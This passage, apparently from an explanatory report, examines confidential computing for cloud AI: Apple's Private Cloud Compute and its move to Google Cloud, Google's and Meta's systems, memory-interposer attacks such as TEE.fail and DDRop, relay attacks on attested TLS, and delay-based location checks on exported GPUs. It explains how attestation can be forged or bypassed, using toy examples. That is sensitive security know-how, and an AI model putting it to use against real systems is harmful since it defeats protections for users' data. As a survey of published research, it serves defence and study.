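Outsiders also cannot rebuild the software from source and compare the result with what Apple ships. This matters because reading the source alone can be misleading. For example, the published code verifies the signature on the token granting token, but that check appeared to be switched off when Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service.

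Even when the set of files is complete, somebody who knows what to look for has to read it. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC to demonstrate this. Their example was Apple Reference Image, a service from September 2026 in which PCC turns raw camera data into a photograph with proof of its origin. They wrote two server programs that processed photographs in the same way, but the second also saved a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model's weights during training. With both programs on the imitation log, the client accepted both and received identical files from them for all 27 test photographs. When they took the second program off the log, the client rejected it.

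The saved numbers were as good as a copy of the picture. For a single input to a simple first layer, each artificial neuron's gradients obey this rule:

weight gradient = bias gradient × input

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input. The program used the photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which in three colours is 12,288 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 48 kilobytes, the size of the saved gradient. The recovered pixels were off by at most 0.00000006.

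Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. Their result follows directly from their decision to list both programs, so it shows what a log check does not rule out but does not measure how likely abuse is. On the real service, researchers could search the published image for code that saves gradients. Husain and Nguyen want Apple to make the search easier by disabling permanent storage and outgoing connections for this task unless an independent auditor has approved them.

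### Who controls the keys

Trail of Bits reviewed PCC in the week Apple announced it, working only from Apple's description. It called the security design excellent. It thought the big question for Apple was whether PCC would ever be used to train models, because a trained model retains data in its weights. It also objected in passing that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Two years later, *OpenPcc* made the objection about keys more prominently, arguing that a service's operator should not also vouch for its hardware.

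Apple designs the chips in its Private Cloud Compute servers, certifies their keys, approves the software and runs the service. It also writes the iPhone software that checks the servers. Customers who rent a confidential virtual machine at least have a chip maker, AMD or Intel, that is separate from the cloud provider.

How much the log helps depends on what a dishonest Apple, or an attacker who had taken over its systems, would do. Suppose either released server software that copied requests. Phones would refuse the software unless its measurement was on the log, and once it was logged, Apple would be expected to publish the image. The log is a good defence against this because even a secret release would leave permanent evidence, though detection may be slow and depends on somebody spotting the bad code.

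The transparency log doesn't protect against a false certificate. Apple could certify a key held outside a genuine server, and the machine holding that key could report the measurement of a clean release while running something else. Phones would accept the machine, and the log would look normal because it lists the clean release. Apple could also change the iPhone's software to skip the check. Researchers might find such a change, but ordinary users can't independently test their phones.

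Apple has some safeguards against false certificates. Before it issues a certificate, it photographs the server's components at the factory, checks the server again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. Ernst & Young examined Apple's account of its controls over this process in a report published by Apple (2026). A fake server would also receive requests from random users, which makes it a poor tool for spying on one person. But most of these safeguards are company procedures that a phone cannot verify.

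So the objection still holds for Apple's own servers, though it matters more to some users than others. PCC gives strong protection against outside hackers and Apple employees acting alone. For users who fear that Apple will secretly turn against them, or that a government will force it to, PCC makes abuse more likely to be discovered eventually but doesn't prove that none is happening.

### The move to Google Cloud

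In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to data centres it does not own. It had built its next generation of models with technology from Google's Gemini models, and it wanted to run the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reports that Apple is also keeping its own servers running.

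The new servers use Intel processors with TDX to isolate the virtual machines, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip as a further root of trust. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture*, the Titan chip sits between the memory that stores a server's start-up code and the rest of the machine.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements and describes several additions to ordinary confidential computing.

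The host of a confidential virtual machine can still learn something from timing and traffic patterns, so Apple applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to the host as well, from the firmware up. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built open-source host software for this purpose. A spying program on the host would then have to be part of the approved software or exploit a flaw in it.

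Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, separate from the transparency log of approved software. Without such a ledger, a customer who verifies an Intel or NVIDIA signature learns that a chip is genuine but not who owns it or where it has been. The ledger should prevent a server outside the fleet from joining just because it has a genuine chip.

At least two roots of trust from independent vendors have to support the software attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. If each root had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.01%. The failures may not be independent, since one attacker with access to a server could try to break both chips. Apple's announcement does not list the components the rule covers or the vendors whose roots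 of trust support each one.

Inside the server, a separate process reads each incoming request first, and a separate confidential virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the attested keys. At short intervals, the server also restarts the shared software that runs the model, so an intruder cannot stay in it for long.

| Failure | Apple's addition | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
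| Somebody adds an altered or foreign server to the fleet | Hardware ledger | Tampering before the server enters the ledger |
| One vendor's signing key leaks | Second root of trust | An attacker breaks both, or the component is not covered |
| Host software spies on the virtual machine | Attested, published host software | A flaw in the approved host software |
| A malicious request takes over the program that reads it | Separate process for reading, separate virtual machine for keys | Theft of whatever data the program is handling |

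The two roots confirm which software is running, but they do not protect against a flaw in the isolation itself. If an attacker found a way to read memory that Intel's processors are supposed to protect, both roots could correctly report approved software while the data leaked. InfoQ's statement that compromising a single vendor is not enough to break the verification is therefore fair, but it does not cover attacks that reach the data without breaking the verification.

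Users now also have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and Google, along with their firmware and supply chains. Google's position is the most delicate because it houses the machines and makes one of the roots of trust. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand that was binding on Google but not on Apple. Google cannot hand over data that it cannot read, and Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so a government could not get a spying version installed by ordering Google alone to do it. But it could make Google give somebody physical access to the servers. The companies have not disclosed which regions the servers are in, so users cannot tell whose laws apply.

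The expansion to Google Cloud partly answers the objection about attestation keys, because Apple has less power to deceive users on rented machines than on its own. Apple needs only its own signature to pass off a fake server on its own hardware, but on Google Cloud it would need false attestations from other companies' hardware. Apple alone still decides which software users' devices trust, though, and it keeps the ledger and writes the iPhone's checking software.

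Apple plans to publish all the software images for these servers and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which would go further than a simulation on a Mac. It also said in June that the service would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, so some early requests may have had less protection than the finished design provides.

The design is also changing in ways that affect the original promises. A revised contents list for Apple's security guide, recorded by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, includes a page on servers that check other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. The device then relies on the first server's software to reject any later server that fails attestation. Another page describes an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection and keeps limited information between requests. This is looser than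 deleting everything after each reply, although a useful assistant can hardly work without keeping some information.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute is a similar system for its Gemini models. It runs them on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that it also uses remote attestation and encryption from the user's device. According to a Google technical brief, the device connects to a front-end server protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. That server opens encrypted connections to the other services and to the TPU machines, which must pass attestation before they can take part. The device relies on this chain of checks for everything behind the front end.

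An outside auditor has reviewed Google's design, but *OpenPcc* notes that Google publishes neither the programs nor their source code. Researchers can therefore inspect much less of Google's system than of Apple's. *OpenPcc* also objects that Google, like Apple, runs both the service and the root of trust, although its comparison table gives Google the top rating for separating the two. The AMD processor at the front is independent of Google, unlike the TPUs behind it.

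Google has also moved further from stateless processing. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory that stays on the servers and works across a user's devices. Apple's original design has to protect a request only until the server answers it, but stored data needs protection for as long as it exists, including through every software update.

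Meta's Private Processing runs in confidential virtual machines and is closer to Apple's approach. In statements quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Meta says that the client compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, and that researchers will get the virtual machine's image. An outside ledger makes it harder for Meta to rewrite the record or show different users different versions, an advantage over a log that Apple publishes itself. The ledger does not protect against every fault in the check, and researchers have reported a flaw that affects Meta's system.

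## Forged attestations and diverted connections

Because of the flaw in how Meta's system connects clients to servers, a client can check a genuine server and still encrypt its data to an impostor. An attacker can also steal a signing key from a chip and use it to sign false attestation reports. In both cases the check passes, so nobody sees a failure to investigate.

### Repeated values in encrypted memory

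TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, recovers secrets from servers whose processors encrypt their memory. The paper on the attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), traces the weakness to a design change made when TEEs moved from personal computers to servers. SGX, an Intel TEE that protects selected parts of a program, originally covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version covers up to a terabyte, but to reach that size Intel gave up randomised encryption, integrity checks and protection against replay.

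Intel's and AMD's server processors now encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A toy cipher shows the problem. It adds a secret number, 37, to each value and takes the remainder after division by 100. A program writes 5, 8, 5 and 5 to one address. The last two columns show the result if the processor also adds a fresh random number at each write.

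| Value written | Deterministic ciphertext | Fresh number | Randomised ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| 8 | 45 | 60 | 05 |
| 5 | 42 | 83 | 25 |
| 5 | 42 | 29 | 71 |

Somebody watching the memory doesn't know the secret number, but can see in the second column that the first, third and fourth values are the same. If the program's published code shows that it always starts by writing 5, the watcher can recognise every later 5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. Cryptographic software is especially exposed, because the order in which it reuses certain values can depend on its secret key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

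Without an integrity check, the processor will decrypt altered ciphertext without detecting the change, and without replay protection it will also accept old ciphertext. In the toy example, an attacker could copy the 42 while the memory held a 5, wait for the program to write an 8, and then put the 42 back. The processor would then read 5 as the current value. If 5 meant "debugging allowed" and 8 meant "debugging forbidden", the attacker would have undone a security setting without learning the secret number.

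Randomised encryption and replay protection take up memory. If the processor kept an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, the counters for a terabyte of memory would fill 125 gigabytes. They would not fit inside the chip, so they would have to sit in the same exposed memory, and the processor would have to check them too.

### Reports from fully updated machines

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. According to Intel, both worked on its third-generation Xeon servers, which use an older type of memory called DDR4. WireTap only read memory, and Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts its cost at about $1,000. Battering RAM could also change what the processor read, which let its creators falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Their university, KU Leuven, gives the cost as less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had already issued software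 fixes for an attack that the same team published in 2024, but the hardware weakness remained.

TEE.fail showed that newer servers with DDR5 memory are also vulnerable, so a provider can no longer cite DDR5 as a defence. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected too. The attacker must control the server's operating system and have physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team spent less than $1,000 and says a hobbyist could do the same.

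The team recovered the keys underlying attestation from Intel machines with the top status, "UpToDate". With such a key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports containing any measurement, and the computer submitting a report did not need a working TEE. Keeping firmware current protects against many other attacks but did not prevent this one.

The attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the team did not break the GPU. They paired a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Composite attestation does not detect the mismatch, because an attacker can forge the processor report to show that the approved software is running. The team demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

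Protecting the attestation key more carefully would not solve the whole problem. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on private data, gives all its validating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained this master key by extracting another key from one machine's TEE, without using its attestation key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but the feature cannot hide it from a device attached to the memory.

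### New attacks in 2026

TEE.fail can only read memory. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on DDR5 servers that can also block selected writes to memory, so the processor carries on with old data, much as it did in the toy example. The parts for the device cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do everything else through software. DDRop works at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which might have exposed the attack.

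On Intel TDX, an attacker can use DDRop to start a virtual machine containing any software, then replace its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's hardware then signs a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. Intel's optional mode with stronger integrity checks would stop the attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but it doesn't prevent this forgery because the attacker is altering their own.

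DDRop needs only one short visit to the server, and two attacks on AMD SEV-SNP need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports using software alone. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a successor that does the same by leaving critical memory protections uninitialised while the security processor's start-up checks still pass. Locks and cameras cannot stop attacks by a provider's own software, so AMD has to fix such flaws in its products.

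### The attacker that vendors exclude

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel plans none either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors.

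This position is partly reasonable in a guarded cloud data centre. The vendors designed server TEEs for buildings where the operator controls who reaches the machines. A remote intruder who takes over the host's software cannot attach anything to the memory, and neither can another customer. The TEE still protects against both, as long as software attacks like Fabricked fail.

But cloud companies also sell confidential computing as protection from the provider. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, somebody could reach the hardware through technicians or contractors, by tampering with it during delivery, or through access that a government compels. Customers still get most of the protection they paid for if they trust the company but worry about its remote administrators, but not if they worry about the company itself or a court order served on it.

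Guards at the customer's own data centre also cannot prevent forgery elsewhere. An attacker with a key stolen through TEE.fail can forge attestation reports on any computer. If the attacker can intercept the customer's connection, they can answer from a machine outside the data centre without touching the genuine server. The guards help only if the customer's verifier can distinguish the genuine server from the attacker's machine.

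The vendors' position doesn't help when the suspected cheat is the machine's owner, who already has physical access and can take as long as the attack requires. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure that handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. They showed that an operator could extract secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected. A model owner who sends weights to a customer's premises depends on the same protection, as would an inspector checking a suspected treaty violator. In both cases, the machine's owner could spend less than $1,000 to forge an attestation report with whatever contents the other party wants to see.

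This weakness was known before the attacks existed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a November 2024 talk which argued that a TEE's location matters and that its physical security is brittle. A group that included people at Google then pushed for improvements to Intel's attestation, but the effort faded when several members moved on to other work.

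### Verifying one server and encrypting to another

A relying party also needs to know that it is talking to the machine described in the attestation report. TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, starts with a handshake in which the client and server agree on a shared secret. The server then proves its identity with a certificate, which normally carries a name that the client recognises. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process.

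*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that Intel's version and a draft IETF standard send the evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The client then learns that a genuine machine is running the approved software, but not whether it is the machine the client wanted. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another server running the same software, which the researchers call a diversion attack. If the attacker owns that server and has broken its TEE, the client has no warning.

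In a relay attack, the client receives a genuine report from one machine while it exchanges keys with another. In a toy version of the key exchange, each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. It then raises the number it receives to its own secret power, divides by 23 again and keeps the remainder. Suppose the client's secret is 3, the impostor's is 6 and the genuine server's is 4.

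| Connection | Numbers sent | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| Client and impostor | 10 and 8 | 6 |
| Impostor and genuine server | 8 and 4 | 2 |

The client sends the nonce 4817 to the impostor, who passes it on to the genuine server. The server returns a signed report containing 4817 and the approved measurement, and the impostor forwards it. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, but the client encrypts its data with a key based on 6, which the impostor knows.

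The client would have detected this if the report had included a value derived from the server's shared secret. The client would have computed a value from 6, but the report would have contained one derived from 2. The impostor could not have changed that value without invalidating the signature.

### Seven ways to bind the evidence

Each hardware attestation report has a field that software fills in, which designers use to tie the report to a connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for this field, all for attestation during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that TLS derives from the client's opening message.

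| What the field contains | Systems that use it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, original version |
| A separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| The early exporter | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's revised specification |
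| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A version of a draft IETF standard |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. A random number or nonce fails, as in the toy example, because an impostor can forward it. The early exporter doesn't help much because TLS calculates it before the server has contributed anything to the shared secret.

A public key is harder to bypass, because the server has to sign part of the handshake with the matching private key, which an impostor normally lacks. If that private key leaks, the impostor can complete the handshake with the client and present the genuine server's evidence. The extra evidence then adds no protection to the connection.

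The team also defined three levels of binding. The weakest ties the evidence to the shared secret, the next ties it to the keys that encrypt the handshake, and the strongest ties it to the keys that encrypt the client's data. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to an IETF mailing list, reported that every design the team had examined by March failed to reach even the weakest level. The team's proposed change to the server's handshake signature reaches the second level. The strongest level is probably impossible during the handshake, because the final keys depend on messages that the server sends after the evidence.

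### CVE-2026-33697

The finding entered the public catalogue of known flaws as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system that lets several organisations compute on private data together. The flaw affects both the AMD and Intel versions. An attacker must extract the server's temporary private key, either through physical access or by exploiting a leak in the processor. No patch existed when the record came out. As partial protection, the record recommends up-to-date firmware, strict checks on every field of the attestation report, and certificate authentication by both sides.

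The developers of Cocos AI accepted the criticism. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina acknowledge that their design relies entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE. They point out that it creates a new key and a new report for every connection, so a stolen key is useful only briefly. However, an attacker who can watch a server's memory continuously could steal the next key as well.

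Trail of Bits, the company that assessed Apple's design, had already reviewed the security of Meta's system but did not find the relay attack. Its review did not use formal methods, the kind of analysis that ProVerif performs.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. It compares the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with the 5.9 for Fabricked, and notes that TEE.fail has no CVE entry. The comparison is not very convincing. TEE.fail has no entry because the vendors treat it as out of scope, so the absence is little indication of the harm it can do. TEE.fail is also one way to steal the key that an attacker needs to exploit CVE-2026-33697.

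Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research broke one way of tying attestation to a network connection and left the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the point is correct. For example, key wrapping still stops an impostor who only forwards a genuine report, provided that the private key stays secret.

### Attestation after the handshake

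The draft IETF standard was withdrawn in July 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived. Sardar and colleagues want developers to move to post-handshake attestation, in which the machine sends its evidence after the connection is established. By then both sides have the final keys, so the evidence can include a value derived from them. An impostor with two separate connections would be caught because the values would not match, as in the toy example.

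The encrypted connection now exists before the client knows what is at the other end, so the client has to hold back its data until the check is complete. But the same method can be used to repeat the check later. Long connections need repeated checks anyway, so Sardar and colleagues consider attestation during the handshake needless complexity. Sardar is also an author of the leading post-handshake proposal, and its formal analysis was still under way when Sardar presented it.

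A new IETF working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is writing the standard. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the group is making formal verification part of its work. A draft of the group's use cases, published by the IETF, calls for binding evidence to the connection, which addresses relay attacks. It also calls for binding evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine, and for using attestation to supplement ordinary authentication instead of replacing it. Both of these measures address diversion.

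*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without requiring developers to change the application, its certificates or its TLS library. The researchers tested it on a confidential virtual machine using Hygon's CSV technology, so its performance on Intel and AMD servers has not yet been shown.

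A sound protocol can still fail if it is carelessly implemented. In August 2026 the makers of Cocos AI disclosed that its AMD version could accept a report whose binding field was empty. Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, moved two of its components to post-handshake attestation in September. A month later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a critical flaw in another Privasys product, whose origin checks were inadequate. Privasys fixed it in new versions.

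### Repairing the hardware or listing the machines

Binding evidence to a connection does not help against a forged report, because the forger can put whatever value the client expects in the report. The lasting remedy is better memory protection. Randomised encryption would hide the repeated values that TEE.fail uses, and replay protection would detect the old data that DDRop leaves behind. Chuang and colleagues say that providing such protection for a terabyte of memory needs more research. Even after a manufacturer succeeds, servers already in use will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

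Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone has discovered the theft. Discovery is difficult because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one and the thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. Revoking the keys of every vulnerable processor would also cover undiscovered thefts, but it would cut off nearly all the servers that offer confidential computing.

A quicker remedy is to accept reports only from registered machines. Each report identifies the processor that produced it, so a verifier can keep a list of processors in places it trusts, much as Apple does with its hardware ledger. An attacker would then have to get a key from, for example, one of 200 processors in a locked building, instead of buying any one of a million genuine processors, breaking it at home and impersonating all the others.

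Contrast, a system for running containers in confidential virtual machines, was vulnerable because it did not check attestation reports against a list of permitted machines. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), versions before 1.16.0 accepted a correct report from any machine. An attacker who had broken one TEE anywhere, and could intercept the network traffic, could impersonate a Contrast service in a well-guarded data centre. The flaw combined forged attestations with diverted connections, so a physical attack on one server made remote attacks on others possible.

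The list of legitimate identifiers must be correct, and participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a relying party is supposed to obtain those identifiers. A cloud customer usually cannot enter the data center to read them from the machines, so the provider has to supply them.

Proof of where a processor is hosted meets some of this need. The cloud provider vouches that a particular processor is in one of its data centres, and the verifier rejects processors that no approved provider vouches for. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks, along with lists of approved processors. The checks exclude machines that attackers keep on their own premises, such as in a garage. But the customer must again trust the provider's word and its physical security, and confidential computing was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

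A registered machine combined with post-handshake attestation is a reasonable defence today for a customer who rents from a reputable cloud. An attacker would need to gain access to one of the listed servers or find a new flaw in its software or processor. The same measures do little against an owner who wants to cheat, because the owner's machine is already on the list and at the declared site. Until processors can resist tampering by their owners, anyone relying on the attestation needs some physical control over the machine, such as tamper-evident seals or inspections, or has to keep their most valuable models and data off it.

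## Checking where exported chips are

In export control, too, the suspected cheat owns the machine. The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade this rule by buying chips in other countries and sending them on to China. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, Dorsey (2026) puts the proceeds from smuggled chips at $2.5 billion. To catch smugglers, the seller or the government must check remotely whether a chip is still in the building the buyer named.

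NVIDIA now requires some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool for checking where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location checking for exported AI chips in general.

### From optional tool to requirement

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free, optional service. Software on the customer's servers collects readings about the GPUs. In May 2026, NVIDIA advertised the service for seeing all of a company's GPUs worldwide, monitoring their health, and checking their integrity cryptographically (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

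The cryptographic check matters most to an export inspector. A GPU's signed attestation report covers its firmware and identifies the individual chip. Anyone who can look up that chip in NVIDIA's sales records can tell which customer should have it.

The signature does not show where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server readings and message travel times to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. The readings are weak evidence if the owner is dishonest, because the owner controls the server and could make it report a false network address. Travel times are harder to fake. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip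 was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool's stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. NVIDIA was under pressure at the time, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week about China's access to its chips.

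NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That figure counts only the chips that report, but investigators want to know about the ones that don't. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, so stolen or diverted chips won't report. To detect them, somebody has to keep a list of every chip that each provider bought and ask about the missing ones. The requirement also leaves gaps, because neither a company that buys servers for its own use nor a front company posing as a neocloud is actually a neocloud. NVIDIA says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be.

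### Distance from delay

Delay-based location rests on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives and then verifies the signature. The time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

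The division by two is there because the signal makes the journey twice. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the answer takes 6 milliseconds:

200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km

The chip is therefore at most 600 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 1 millisecond, only 5 milliseconds are left for travel, and the true limit is 500 km. The landmark's operator can subtract that millisecond only if they are sure the chip can't sign faster. If signing took 100 milliseconds, it would add 10,000 km to the limit, and the measurement would be useless because a circle of that radius covers half the Earth. To avoid this, the chip and the landmark can agree on a secret first. The chip then uses the secret to compute a reply to the timed message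 very quickly, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart, and the chip is within 600 km of one and 700 km of the other. The two circles overlap in an area that measures 300 km along the line between the landmarks.

According to Dorsey, people have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100s, and it can identify which country a chip is in without any change to the hardware. How well it works depends on geography. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 19 milliseconds can't have come from Hainan. It would be hard to distinguish Singapore from Malaysia using the same landmark. If a data centre is 100 km from the Chinese border, even a landmark in the next room would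 have to receive a reply within 1 millisecond to rule out China.

### Slower signals, copied keys and relays

A dishonest owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot send it before the nonce arrives. Delay only enlarges the circle, so it cannot make a distant chip seem near. The table shows this for a hypothetical chip whose declared site is 250 km from the landmark.

| Situation | Chip's real distance | Round-trip time | What the landmark concludes |
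|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at the declared site | 250 km | 4 ms | Within 400 km |
| Same chip, with 8 ms of added delay | 250 km | 12 ms | Within 1,200 km |
| Chip moved abroad | 2,000 km | 24 ms | Within 2,400 km |
| Chip moved, copy of its key left at the site | 2,000 km | 4 ms | Within 400 km, which is false |

Dorsey argues that a suspiciously large circle would itself show that the owner is hiding something. But a congested network also enlarges the circle, so the landmark should measure the delay many times and keep the shortest result. One fast answer is enough to prove that a chip is near, because a chip that has been moved abroad can never produce one. A chip that is where its owner claims will normally produce a few fast answers in a week.

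The last row of the table shows the serious failure. The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip if the owner has copied the key. TEE.fail extracted keys from processors but not from GPUs. An owner with thousands of smuggled GPUs would have a strong reason to try to extract their keys.

An owner can also defeat a carelessly designed check by leaving an ordinary computer at the declared site to relay messages to and from the distant chip. This works if the landmark times a simple network signal and collects the signed report separately, because the computer at the site can answer the timed signal at once and forward the chip's genuine signature later. The relay attacks on attested TLS exploit the same fault. The relay doesn't help if the chip has to sign the number that the landmark is timing, because the number still has to travel to the distant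 chip and back.

The claim that an owner can only add delay is also not quite right, because a chain of microwave towers can carry signals faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, about 1.5 times the speed of light in fibre, so a chip could answer from 900 km away in 6 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

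### The November licence rules

A GPU that stays in a Malaysian data centre and passes every location check could still be training a model for a company in Beijing. Location checks do not show who is renting a chip or what it is computing, which other proposals try to establish.

In November 2026 the US government extended its export rules to cover such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which took effect on publication while the public could still comment. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, throughout. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

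A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, ship them between foreign countries, or transfer them within a country if it knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS judges each application individually, and systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

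If a data centre that already has its chips later begins to supply that much computing power to such customers, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, also needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains what counts as significant. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

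1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore about 95 servers with eight H100s each. Data centres networked to share work as a unified whole count as one. A provider that rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two such sites is over the limit, although 500 at a single site would be under it.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the government receives certain reports. The rule formally rescinds a worldwide licensing scheme dating from January 2025, which the government never enforced, and makes it harder for chip designers in some countries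 to show that their products fall outside the controls.

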